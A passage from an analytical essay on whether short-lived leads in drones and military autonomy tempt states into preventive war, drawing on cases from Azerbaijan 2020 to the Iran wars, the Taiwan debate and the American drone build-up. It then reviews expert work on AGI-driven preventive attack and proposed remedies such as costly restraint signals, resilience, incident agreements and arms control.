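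President Aliyev of Azerbaijan has given more than one account of why the war began. In the 2021 interview he said that Armenia had opened fire first and that Azerbaijan had responded. That same month he told the Turkish news agency Anadolu that Armenia had been preparing for a new war. But in November 2022 he told soldiers in Shusha that Azerbaijan would never have started the war if it had been afraid of anyone. He complained that negotiations had been freezing the dispute, and he did not mention drones.

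Aliyev has praised drones for helping to win the Nagorno-Karabakh war. Duvar English's *Aliyev admits Azerbaijan started the Nagorno-Karabakh war* reports that he also credited other Turkish weapons and the Turkish president's early statements of support. The closest he came to linking drones with his decision about when to fight was a remark in the 2021 interview that he had approved changes to the war plan over the years as Azerbaijan's technology improved.

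Turkish backing explains the timing better. In July 2020 Azerbaijani and Armenian troops clashed on their border. Azerbaijan used advanced Israeli drones but still lost 12 soldiers, including a major general, while Armenia lost five. From 29 July to 10 August Turkish and Azerbaijani forces held large joint exercises, and Turkey left F-16 fighters behind, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Erdogan Seeks to Upend Kremlin-Backed Status Quo in Nagorno-Karabakh*. Azerbaijan attacked seven weeks after the exercises ended. Cheterian argues that Turkey's direct participation tipped the balance because it combined satellites, aircraft, drones and artillery in a single system. Russian sources claimed that about 600 Turkish officers took part.

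This explanation overlaps with the one based on drones, because the TB2s were also Turkish and Azerbaijan reportedly bought them only that June. Nobody can say how the war would have gone if Azerbaijan had had only the Turkish officers or only the TB2s.

Failed talks also contributed to the war. In August 2019 Armenia's prime minister, Nikol Pashinyan, declared in Nagorno-Karabakh's capital that the region was Armenia, "and that's it". Grigoryan (2024), in *Revolutionary Governments, Recklessness, and War*, blames the war on the diplomacy of Pashinyan's government, which had come to power through mass protests in 2018. Pashinyan also misjudged the military balance. After the July 2020 clashes he said they had proved his government's assessment of it sober and accurate. Armenia may therefore have refused terms it would have accepted had it known it was weaker.

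A third explanation is domestic. After the general's death in July, about 30,000 people gathered in Baku and called for war, and some broke into parliament. Oil income was falling, and the pandemic had added to the government's troubles. In *Agent and Structure*, De Castro Nogueira (2023) asks why Azerbaijan launched a full-scale war in 2020 and not in 2016, when it was already richer and better armed than Armenia. The thesis concludes that opportunities abroad shaped the decision but that the war also served to divert attention from problems at home.

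De Castro Nogueira also cites Alexander Iskandaryan's argument that Azerbaijan's timing was perfect because outside powers were busy. The United States had an election coming, Russia was worried about Belarus and Ukraine, and everyone was dealing with the pandemic. If Azerbaijan's leaders thought this way, they did see a short window, but its causes were diplomatic.

Azerbaijan would probably have fought for the territory at some point even without a lead in drones, since it had wanted the land back for 26 years. The drones may have made the attack easier to approve. Two earlier presidents had lost power after defeats in Nagorno-Karabakh, and Cheterian thinks Aliyev could not risk heavy casualties. A weapon expected to limit them would have mattered a great deal to him, whether or not Armenia was about to find a way to counter it.

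### Operation Spider's Web

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service attacked bombers at air bases deep inside Russia with 117 small drones. Its agents had hidden the drones in wooden cabins on lorries. The drivers parked near the bases, apparently without knowing what they were carrying. The cabin roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out. One of the bases, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10 of them.

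Ukraine's advantage was concealment. Pilots steered the drones over Russian mobile networks, and Ukraine's security service said that if the signal failed, software took over and flew a planned route. Russia had drones at least as good as these, but it lacked a defence against drones launched from lorries on its own roads, which it could add as soon as it knew about the danger.

President Volodymyr Zelensky said that the operation had taken more than 18 months to prepare, and its planners risked discovery throughout. If the chance of discovery had been 5 percent a month, the plan would have had only a 40 percent chance of staying secret that long. In Axelrod and Iliev's terms, the capability had low persistence and almost no stealth, so it was worth saving only for very high stakes, such as the chance to hit a large part of Russia's bomber fleet standing in the open.

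The raid is therefore a good example of a state using a short-lived advantage while it could. But Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than three years, so the advantage affected the timing of the raid and had no part in starting the war.

A government at peace could prepare the same kind of attack to start a war. Its rival might then fear that any lorry near an air base was a weapon, and want to strike first in a crisis. The temptation would come from the advantage of moving first rather than from a short-lived military advantage.

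### Israel, the United States and Iran

Twelve days later Israel used a similar method to begin a war with Iran. Its agents had smuggled explosive drones into the country, and on the night of 13 June 2025 they launched the drones at air defences and missile launchers. At the same time, Israeli aircraft bombed nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and scientists. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, and a ceasefire took effect two days later.

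Israel's leaders thought they had limited time to act, and they said so publicly. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said on the first day of the attack that Iran had enough enriched uranium for nine bombs and could build a weapon within a year, or even a few months. He also warned that Iran planned to have 10,000 ballistic missiles within three years. This is the argument of a declining state that fears its rival will soon cross the nuclear threshold. American intelligence agencies were less alarmed, and Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon.

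Israel also had an unusual opportunity. In October 2024 its aircraft had destroyed much of Iran's best air-defence equipment. Hezbollah, which might have retaliated on Iran's behalf, had lost its leader and many of its rockets that autumn. Netanyahu said that he ordered preparations for the attack soon afterwards, in November. Iran would probably repair its radars and buy new missiles in time, which would end the opportunity.

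Israel feared Iran's uranium and ballistic missiles, and its opportunity came from gaps in Iran's air defences and the weakness of Iran's ally. Neither the fear nor the opportunity came from autonomy, though the smuggled drones helped to widen those gaps on the first night. Israeli aircraft had already struck Iran successfully the previous October, so Israel would probably have attacked in June without the drones, though it might have lost aircraft. Iran launched more than 100 drones at Israel on the first day, but Israel and its partners shot down nearly all of them.

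Levy's warning about targets that can rebuild applied to Iran. On 28 February 2026, only eight months after the ceasefire, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, on a much larger scale. President Donald Trump justified the war by citing the threat from Iran's nuclear programme and missiles. The two sides agreed to another ceasefire in early April.

This time, the official reasoning did include uncrewed weapons. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told reporters in early March that within a year or 18 months Iran would have had so many short-range missiles and drones that no one could have acted against it. This is a preventive argument in which drones are part of the coming power shift. Rubio also said that Israel had been about to attack, that Iran would then have struck American forces and that the United States had moved first to reduce its losses. This reason is closer to preemption,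 though the expected Iranian strike would have been a response to an Israeli one.

Rubio's argument was about quantity. Cheap drones and missiles can use up a defender's interceptors, which take much longer to build, even if none of the drones can choose its own target. The period in question was also a year or more, like the slow build-ups of earlier wars. The nuclear programme, the missiles and Iran's visible weakness after 2025 were probably enough on their own to bring about the attack.

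The United States had a lead over Iran in military AI. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* says Maven, the American targeting system, speeds up targeting decisions tenfold. But Iran could not have copied Maven within months, and American leaders did not present the war as a chance to use Maven before it lost its value.

### Taiwan and the year 2027

The most discussed window of the 2020s has not led to war. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told a Senate committee that China might try to take Taiwan within six years, or by 2027. That year is also the hundredth anniversary of China's army and a target date in its modernisation plans. In 2023 William Burns, the director of the CIA, said that Xi Jinping had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by 2027, but that this did not mean Xi had decided to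 do so.

Critics object that a country's readiness to attack is weak evidence that it intends to. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress in June 2021 that China had little intention of seizing Taiwan by force in the near future. In March 2026 American intelligence agencies assessed that China did not plan to invade in 2027 and had no fixed timetable for unification.

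The date also fits window theory less well than people often assume. Reaching a new level of strength in 2027 would give China a reason to hurry only if it expected its position to worsen afterwards. Hal Brands and Michael Beckley argued in their 2022 book *Danger Zone* that economic and demographic problems would soon erode China's power, and that its leaders might therefore gamble in the 2020s. Their argument concerns decline over decades, and drones have only a small part in it.

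American commanders want drones mainly to make a quick invasion of Taiwan impossible. Admiral Samuel Paparo, who took over the Indo-Pacific command in 2024, said that year that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Thousands of uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft would hold up an invasion for about a month while other American forces arrived. If this worked, China could not win quickly enough to take advantage of a brief military lead.

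The plan depends on drones that work. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), relaying The Wall Street Journal, described exercises in which software failed to identify targets or coordinate groups of vehicles. An uncrewed boat went out of control after its rudder malfunctioned. A Pentagon analysis found that many of the systems would be vulnerable if an enemy jammed their communications and satellite navigation, as China probably would.

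### The American response to China's drones

In September 2025, at a parade in Beijing, China displayed several models of drone that could fly without a pilot beside fighter jets. Three American defence and intelligence officials later said the Pentagon had concluded from the parade that its own programme for uncrewed combat aircraft was behind. *Mutually automated destruction*, a New York Times article published in the Indian Express, reports that officials then pressed American companies to move faster. The weapons company Anduril began making a similar aircraft, the Fury, in Ohio in March 2026, three months ahead of schedule.

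It is uncertain whether China leads. A parade shows that a state has built some aircraft, but not that it has fielded them with trained units. The Indian Express says it is unclear which country is furthest ahead, because budgets are secret and many programmes are still in development. Intelligence services watch other countries' factories, arms sales and parades for clues. Officials who want money for drones also have a reason to describe the gap as large, much as supporters of new missiles did in the late 1970s.

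Before the parade, American leaders had already started to talk about falling behind. In a July 2025 memo quoted in Defence Blog's *Pentagon orders rapid drone build-up*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that adversaries had a "head start" in small drones and that the United States would dominate the field by the end of 2027. He wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026, with units in the Indo-Pacific getting them first. Fox News' *Hegseth tears up red tape, orders Pentagon to begin drone surge* adds that he allowed colonels and navy captains to buy and test drones themselves. The boards that approve arming drones now had to answer requests within 30 days.

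On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star general or admiral. Army Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) reports him saying that war was changing faster than the process that supports it. The command is supposed to put engineers and companies in direct contact with front-line units and to expand whatever does well in exercises or combat. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes him as saying that the lesson of Ukraine is the need to adapt and that no one type of drone wins wars. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which the two men in charge of preparing the command repeated the point.

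A government that can adapt within months has less to fear from any single rival system. The command is therefore a bet that the United States can learn to adapt faster, though a large peacetime organisation may find that harder than Ukraine did.

The Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a 30 November memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for it to begin operating. The Pentagon planned to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create a command under existing law, but giving it its own budget and buying powers may require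 new legislation. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reports doubts about support in Congress.

Hegseth named the preparatory project after the battle of Agincourt in 1415, where English longbowmen defeated a larger French army. Vincent points out that France went on to win the war, so England's lead in one weapon did not bring it a lasting gain.

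So far, American officials who believed they were behind have spent money and changed procedures. There is no public sign that they considered attacking China's drone factories. Such an attack would risk nuclear war over a gap that they expect to close by building drones, and China's drone industry is far too large to destroy in a few raids. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, describes the AI weapons of all three big military powers as a deterrent. Secret attack plans may exist, as they did in the 1960s for strikes on Chinese nuclear sites.

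American rearmament could still tempt China to attack first. If Chinese leaders think they are ahead in drones, they know that Hegseth has publicly promised to end their lead by the end of 2027. That is about 28 months after the parade, similar to the two years that Japan expected to stay ahead at sea in 1941. But China has little reason to trust the deadline, since the last large American drone programme missed its own. To attack for this reason, China would also have to believe that drones decide whether an army can cross a strait and hold an island, but ships, missiles and submarines matter at least as much there.

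### How much five decisions can tell

Azerbaijan's attack, the Ukrainian raid, the two wars with Iran and American rearmament make five decisions, and in none of them did a government at peace attack because of a brief lead in autonomy. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because even if such leads were behind as many as 45 percent of all decisions of this kind, a random sample of five would still contain no example about one time in 20.

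The five cases are also not a random sample. Four are attacks, which make news, and as with the earlier wars, nobody has counted how often a side held a lead and did not attack.

The evidence of motive is also thinner than for Japan in 1941, because it consists of speeches, interviews and anonymous briefings instead of minutes of secret meetings. Aliyev's account of who started his war changed within 14 months. Rubio's remarks are more useful because he made them within days of the decision, but he was defending it to the public.

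A senior American official argued that a coming buildup of missiles and drones was a reason to attack now, which shows that the preventive motive can apply to uncrewed weapons. Azerbaijan's war shows that drones can make the likely losses from a long-desired attack seem low enough for a government to order it.

The cases provide the least evidence about autonomy itself. People piloted most of the drones in these wars or programmed their routes in advance, and software that selects targets played a small part at most. The cases could not have shown a strong effect of autonomy, because no government in these disputes had an autonomous force large enough to win a war before its rival caught up.

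## Expert analyses of AI and preventive attack, and proposed remedies

Experts on AI and preventive attack often conflate two claims. One is that present-day military autonomy creates leads that tempt their holders to attack, as A's three months with jam-proof drones might. The other is that a future general AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals and keep that position, and that a rival might go to war to stop the owner from gaining it.

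Evidence about short-lived advantages in military autonomy is poor evidence about permanent domination through AI, and vice versa. A drone that flies through jamming does not show that AI could ever disarm a nuclear power, and a government that would risk war to avoid permanent domination might still ignore a rival's better guidance modules. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* avoids confusing the two by discussing only existing technology, although many of its points could also apply to the next generation of AI.

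### Misplaced confidence in new military AI

Horowitz's 2026 article in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* builds on papers he has published since 2018. He has long held that states gain from a new technology mainly by working out how to fight with it, and less by leading in the technology itself. If he is right, A's software would be of little use until A's officers had changed their plans and training, which could take longer than three months.

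His 2019 paper *When Speed Kills* is about the fear of losing quickly. If AI speeds up conventional war, a government may worry that it will be defeated before it has time to think, and so plan to launch nuclear weapons at the first warning or let local commanders launch them. B could do something similar without nuclear weapons by ordering its drone crews to launch their drones at the first sign of an attack. A false alarm might then start a war.

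In 2026 Horowitz asked how people's trust in a new military technology changes over time. At first they expect too much of it and stop looking for its mistakes. In 2003, for example, American Patriot missile crews relied too heavily on a system for telling friend from foe and fired on friendly aircraft. After some failures, trust can fall too far. Leading Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles even though better rifles were ready. With experience, people's expectations come to match how the technology performs.

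Horowitz thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous, because a military might believe that AI surveillance gives it an advantage and take more risks in a crisis. He treats the sequence as a simplified model and says there is too little evidence from nuclear forces to support even a weak empirical claim. If the model is right, a state with a three-month lead may lose it before its early overconfidence fades, so it would have to assess its new drones when its judgement is worst. A military that trusted the drones too little would miss a real opportunity to attack.

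Training may help, since Horowitz and Lauren Kahn found that people with only a little knowledge of AI tend to be overconfident in it. Better analysis could help too. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* argues that a state that can process more information with algorithms is more likely to identify windows of opportunity and risk. Better analysis would expose imaginary windows, but also reveal real ones that governments used to miss. If Van Evera is right that most windows are imaginary, it should prevent more attacks than it encourages.

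### Would states attack to stop a decisive advantage?

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival's aggressive bid for AI dominance. The sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The threat of sabotage is supposed to deter such bids, because a state gains little from a project that its rivals will wreck.

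For the threat to work, each state must know what would provoke an attack. *Refining MAIM*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that the original proposal did not define this precisely. Hendrycks, who co-wrote the proposal, has since given the example of thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help. He expects this process to take months to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, which would give a rival time to notice and respond. If the trigger stays vague, one state may provoke an attack by accident, or another may attack a harmless project.

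A rival must also be able to see what the other side is building. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, assumes that China will watch American projects closely and that American security is probably too weak to prevent this. But influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that language models can develop into superintelligence. China might therefore see an American project clearly and still not feel threatened by it.

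The same assumptions can support an argument against racing at all. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race to build it would make war between great powers more likely. The greater the advantage, the more a rival would risk to stop another state from gaining it.

RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, a game that RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. Each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if both had. Similarly, two states might both race because neither wants to be the only one that held back. The basic game doesn't give them a reason to attack,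 because neither player is in decline and neither can stop the other from moving. RAND's Breakwater game is more relevant to preventive war because its players can attack.

### Four things that raise or lower the pressure

War over AI is unlikely in absolute terms, according to *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025), which examines three scenarios in which a state might attack to secure the advantages of artificial general intelligence (AGI) or deny them to a rival. RAND also released the study as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. *Import AI 430* (Clark, 2025) quotes four variables from that version, which determine how strong the pressure to attack would be.

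The first factor is the expected power shift. Leaders are most likely to attack if they believe AGI will bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting lead for whoever develops it first. If AI spreads slowly through the economy and the armed forces, a state that is behind may think it still has time to catch up. A's drone software changes the balance quickly, but the change is neither decisive nor lasting.

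Leaders also have to believe an attack would work. If AGI needs a few enormous data centres, a rival can find and bomb them. Bombing would achieve much less if the developer had spread its computers over many protected sites, as the study recommends. B's drone programmers do not need enormous data centres to finish a software update, so A would struggle to stop them by bombing.

The third variable is how much the attacker could lose from each kind of attack. A covert cyberattack might risk little, while bombing a nuclear power's data centres could lead to the attacker's destruction. According to the study, leaders might risk using force if they thought that they could avoid a general war and that they would otherwise be at the mercy of enemies committed to destroying them. The pressure to attack could therefore lead to sabotage far more often than to open war.

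Finally, it matters whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. The study counts excessive demands from a stronger rival as conflict, even if the two never fight. This resembles Fearon's argument that a declining state fears the peace it will have to accept. A and B score high on this variable, since both claim the same province and each expects the other to press its claim when it can.

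Burdette and Demelash think a state is relatively more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. Window theory offers a possible reason. A state that already has AGI might be able to attack at low risk, while a state trying to prevent a monopoly would have to fight with its existing weapons against a rival that may soon have better ones. By the same reasoning, A is more likely to attack just after it fields its new drones than B is just before. But A's lead is much less valuable than a monopoly on AGI, so A has much less to protect by fighting.

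### Why a first mover may gain less than it hopes

Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the research centre Perry World House, argues that even a very intelligent machine cannot reliably outguess an opponent who acts unpredictably in war. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who chooses at random will win a third of the games against anyone. Germany's attack on France in 1940 succeeded, but French and British generals could have cut off the German army if they had understood the plan sooner. AGI might have identified the plan as the best one available, but the attack would still have been a gamble.

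Speed also has limits. Swarms of drones might overwhelm a local defence, but any system that gives one side a clear advantage becomes the other side's main target. Responses to drones in Ukraine have included jammers and simple nets. Weisiger expects an army using AGI to lose equipment constantly, so its success would depend partly on how fast it could replace its losses. Even if it won, it would have to govern people who did not want it there, which the United States failed to do in Afghanistan and Iraq despite its military superiority.

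Weisiger concludes that preemptive and preventive wars over AGI are unlikely if leaders share his view of AGI's limits. His argument applies best to wars between advanced militaries that can adapt. He accepts that AI would widen the gap between such militaries and those unprepared for modern war. By 2020, Armenia had failed for four years to adapt to Azerbaijan's drones, so the existence of a good countermeasure did not help it much.

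Nuclear weapons limit the gains further. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will not allow a state to destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces in a first strike or to build a perfect defence against them. The rival can use decoys, move weapons at random, disconnect computers from networks and find other ways to deliver its warheads, and the attacker could never test its whole plan in advance.

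According to Horowitz, an attacker trying to destroy missile launchers that move by road would have to track all of them at once, pass their positions to its forces and hit them before they moved. If it had a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and each attempt was independent, it would have only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. On average, two or three would survive, and each could destroy a city.

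Leaders may get this calculation wrong. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about a technology, even if they are mistaken. A state might attack because it feared that its rival would soon be able to disarm it, even if that was impossible. Miles Brundage similarly warns that a state with this fear may feel it must strike first.

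Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, give reasons both for and against expecting a preventive attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking another nuclear power over an activity that looks harmless. But American leaders risked nuclear war in the 1962 Cuban missile crisis, and leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, particularly if they could see its AI improving itself very rapidly.

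The first of these reasons for restraint already looks weak. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which suggests he does not regard AI as science fiction. The fear of nuclear war is a better reason to expect restraint, because it does not depend on leaders' ignorance of AI. But that fear would do less to deter a covert attack that the victim could not trace.

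### Which arguments apply to a short lead

If a rival's decisive advantage is ever worth fighting to prevent, the main reason is that it would last. In the earlier bargaining example, A and B are evenly matched and each holds half the province. Peace is worth 5 years of the whole province's income to A, and a war now is worth 4. If B will gain a decisive advantage next year and take everything for good, waiting is worth only 0.5 years of income, so A does better to attack.

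If B's lead lasts only three months and A can recover its half afterward, A loses at most an eighth of a year's income. Waiting is then worth about 4.9, so A should not attack. But if B could use those three months to seize A's half and fortify it so that A could not retake it, A would be nearly as badly off as if B's lead were permanent. With these figures, A does better to attack if it thinks the chance of such a loss is above about 20 percent.

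Much of the argument about superintelligence therefore does not apply to a drone race, unless a brief lead would allow a lasting conquest. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence does not apply either, because neither A nor B has nuclear weapons. His point about testing applies only in part. A cannot rehearse a whole war, but it can try out one raid, and a raid on a village does not have to work perfectly.

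Weisiger's argument about countermeasures applies best, because it describes what has already happened to drones in Ukraine, whereas for AGI it is a prediction. The uncertainty that Rendall and colleagues describe also applies. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that existing tests measure it badly, so two states could each expect to win. Neither A nor B could safely dismiss the other's drones as science fiction, because such drones are already in use.

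Sabotage may be more useful in a short race than in a long one. Delaying B by two months would hardly change a contest for permanent dominance, but it would extend A's lead from three months to five. A would then have more time to attack and less reason to hurry.

Rendall and colleagues also worry that an AI race would make war over Taiwan more likely, because Taiwanese factories produce a large share of the world's advanced chips. Drone guidance modules use much less powerful chips, so a drone race would probably increase that risk less.

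### Promises of restraint

A state that is about to gain an advantage could try to persuade its rivals that it will not misuse that advantage. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could do this to make a preventive attack less likely if other governments feared that it would use powerful AI to destroy their independence. In the drone example, A would need to reassure B before A's software was ready, when B might be tempted to strike first.

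Patell and Guest describe a power shift problem, which is an extreme form of the commitment problem. A fine that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer. They also describe a type shift problem, in which a peaceful government may become aggressive, or lose office to an aggressive one, by the time it has the power.

The usual remedy is a costly signal, meaning an action that a state with bad intentions would be unwilling to take. Spending money alone does not work well as a signal, because an aggressive state has more to gain than a peaceful one from avoiding attack until it is strong, and would gladly pay to look peaceful. Costs that continue whatever the state does, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fail for the same reason.

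A signal of restraint works better if the state sending it would lose something by attacking. A leader can promise restraint publicly, so that breaking the promise would damage the country's reputation. But voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a state with a decisive advantage might not need a good reputation. Patell and Guest find more promise in a deposit that the state would lose if it broke its word and otherwise get back.

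The deposit would have to be larger than the gain from aggression. Suppose A holds half the province and its new drones will raise its chance of winning a war to 0.7. War would then be worth six years of the province's income to A, and peace would be worth five, so a deposit of slightly more than one year's income would remove the temptation to attack. If A could take the whole province without risk, it would have to deposit five years' income, and still more if it could also take the rest of B. A third country would need to hold the money and decide who had started the fighting, which is often disputed.

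A state could also try to make its own aggression impossible, through measures that Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees. One example is an AI system that reliably refuses to help violate another country's sovereignty. Developers do not yet know how to make refusals fully reliable, and anyone with access to the system's internal settings can often undo them with little effort. A rival would also have to check that there was no second, secret system. State A could program its drones not to cross the border, but its engineers could reverse this with an update, and State B would have no sure way to know.

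Short leads make restraint easier to promise. Patell and Guest point out that a rival that expects the advantage to be temporary needs reassurance only until it ends. A government is also less likely to change its character within three months than over many years. However, three months may be too short to negotiate a deposit or set up inspections, so A and B would have to agree on these measures before either side took the lead.

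### Making an attack less useful

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) suggest that the United States should prepare to withstand a rival's advantage instead of concentrating on winning the AI race. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons, without slowing AI development. The strategy draws on the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry, when each side could survive an attack well enough to respond.

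B could become more resilient without matching A's software, for example by spreading its drones over many depots, covering supply roads with nets and keeping guns that work against any kind of drone. If these measures lowered A's chance of winning from 0.70 to 0.55, that chance would be just below 0.56, the threshold at which A does better to attack in Fearon's version of the bargaining model.

Resilience, unlike a promise, does not depend on A's goodwill. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes it, together with mutual restraint and assurance, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. The main objection is that resilience takes time to build. If A sees B moving its depots and putting up nets, A may conclude that its advantage will end sooner than expected and attack before B has finished. States can reduce this danger by building such defences before a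 rival takes the lead.

Threatening retaliation is another way to prevent an attack, but Mueller points out that it works badly against sabotage when the victim cannot tell who was responsible. A defence does not depend on knowing who the attacker is.

### Sharing information about accidents

A short-lived advantage is more dangerous if an accident happens while it lasts. Suppose one of A's drones loses its way and strikes a village in B. B may think the attack has begun, and A may find it hard to prove that a software error caused the strike.

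Horowitz suggests an agreement on autonomous incidents, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. Under that agreement, the two navies gave notice of certain activities and shared information to avoid misunderstandings. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about the autonomous systems they had deployed. Horowitz thinks that the original agreement mildly reduced the risk of accidental conflict and that a new one would work best in peacetime.

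Horowitz worries most that disclosure might reveal what a state's systems can do or help its rival make better ones. If A explained why its drone went off course, B might learn how to misdirect A's other drones. He thinks it would be easiest to share technology that makes weapons safer without making them more capable, but it is not yet clear how to do this. An agreement would also do nothing to stop a deliberate attack, and A could even call one an accident to delay B's response.

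### Rules on autonomous weapons

In November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. If states accepted and kept effective limits on weapons that choose their own targets, no state could gain a large lead in autonomous targeting. Limits would help most with immature capabilities, such as swarming, because states have not yet built their forces around them.

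Verification is the main obstacle to agreements limiting military AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. AI's military and civilian uses are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both military and commercial secrets. A state cannot tell from outside whether a rival's drone waits for a person to approve each target, and the rival could remove that requirement with an update. A state that secretly broke such an agreement might then gain the kind of lead it was meant to prevent.

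Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example through special hardware or marks that others can check. Companies might join to win government contracts or keep access to important markets. Such standards could help B count A's military systems, but B would still not know how well they worked.

Rules on target selection would also have little effect on the present race, which is mainly about navigation and terminal guidance. If the rules covered only weapons that select targets on their own, A's lead in terminal guidance would be legal. Diplomats work much more slowly than programmers, so the rules are more likely to shape future leads than to end current ones.

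### Does openness close a window or advertise it?

Most of these remedies require states to reveal information. In her chapter of the collection she wrote with colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period when states do not know how far their rivals have got with AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Brundage disagrees about speed because he thinks competitive pressure already leads companies to neglect safety and security.

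Transparency and speed affect a short lead differently. If both sides develop drones faster but keep them secret, each has more reason to fear an unexpected disadvantage. If they reveal more without developing faster, the effect depends on what they reveal and when.

B would benefit from demonstrating a countermeasure that its troops already have. Suppose A thinks its new drones give it a 0.70 chance of winning, but B's guns and nets have cut the true chance to 0.55. If B hides these defenses, A may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. The demonstration would help A's engineers look for a response, but finding one would take time.

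Announcing a future capability can encourage an attack. If B says that its drones will be immune to jamming by June, A knows to attack before then. Hegseth's public deadline of 2027 for American drones has the same drawback. A state that is behind would often do better to announce a new defence only after fielding it.

A has a different problem. A demonstration might win concessions from B, but it would also prompt B's engineers to start working on a countermeasure. A's advantage would then end sooner, which is good for peace only if A does not respond by attacking at once.

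Openness about AI can be risky even within a single government. Clark asks whether officials should tell leaders how powerful future AI may become, since leaders who believe it can give a decisive advantage are more likely to consider an attack. Accurate information about present military autonomy is more likely to discourage an attack, because a new drone usually adds less to an army's strength than leaders might expect from its hit rate.
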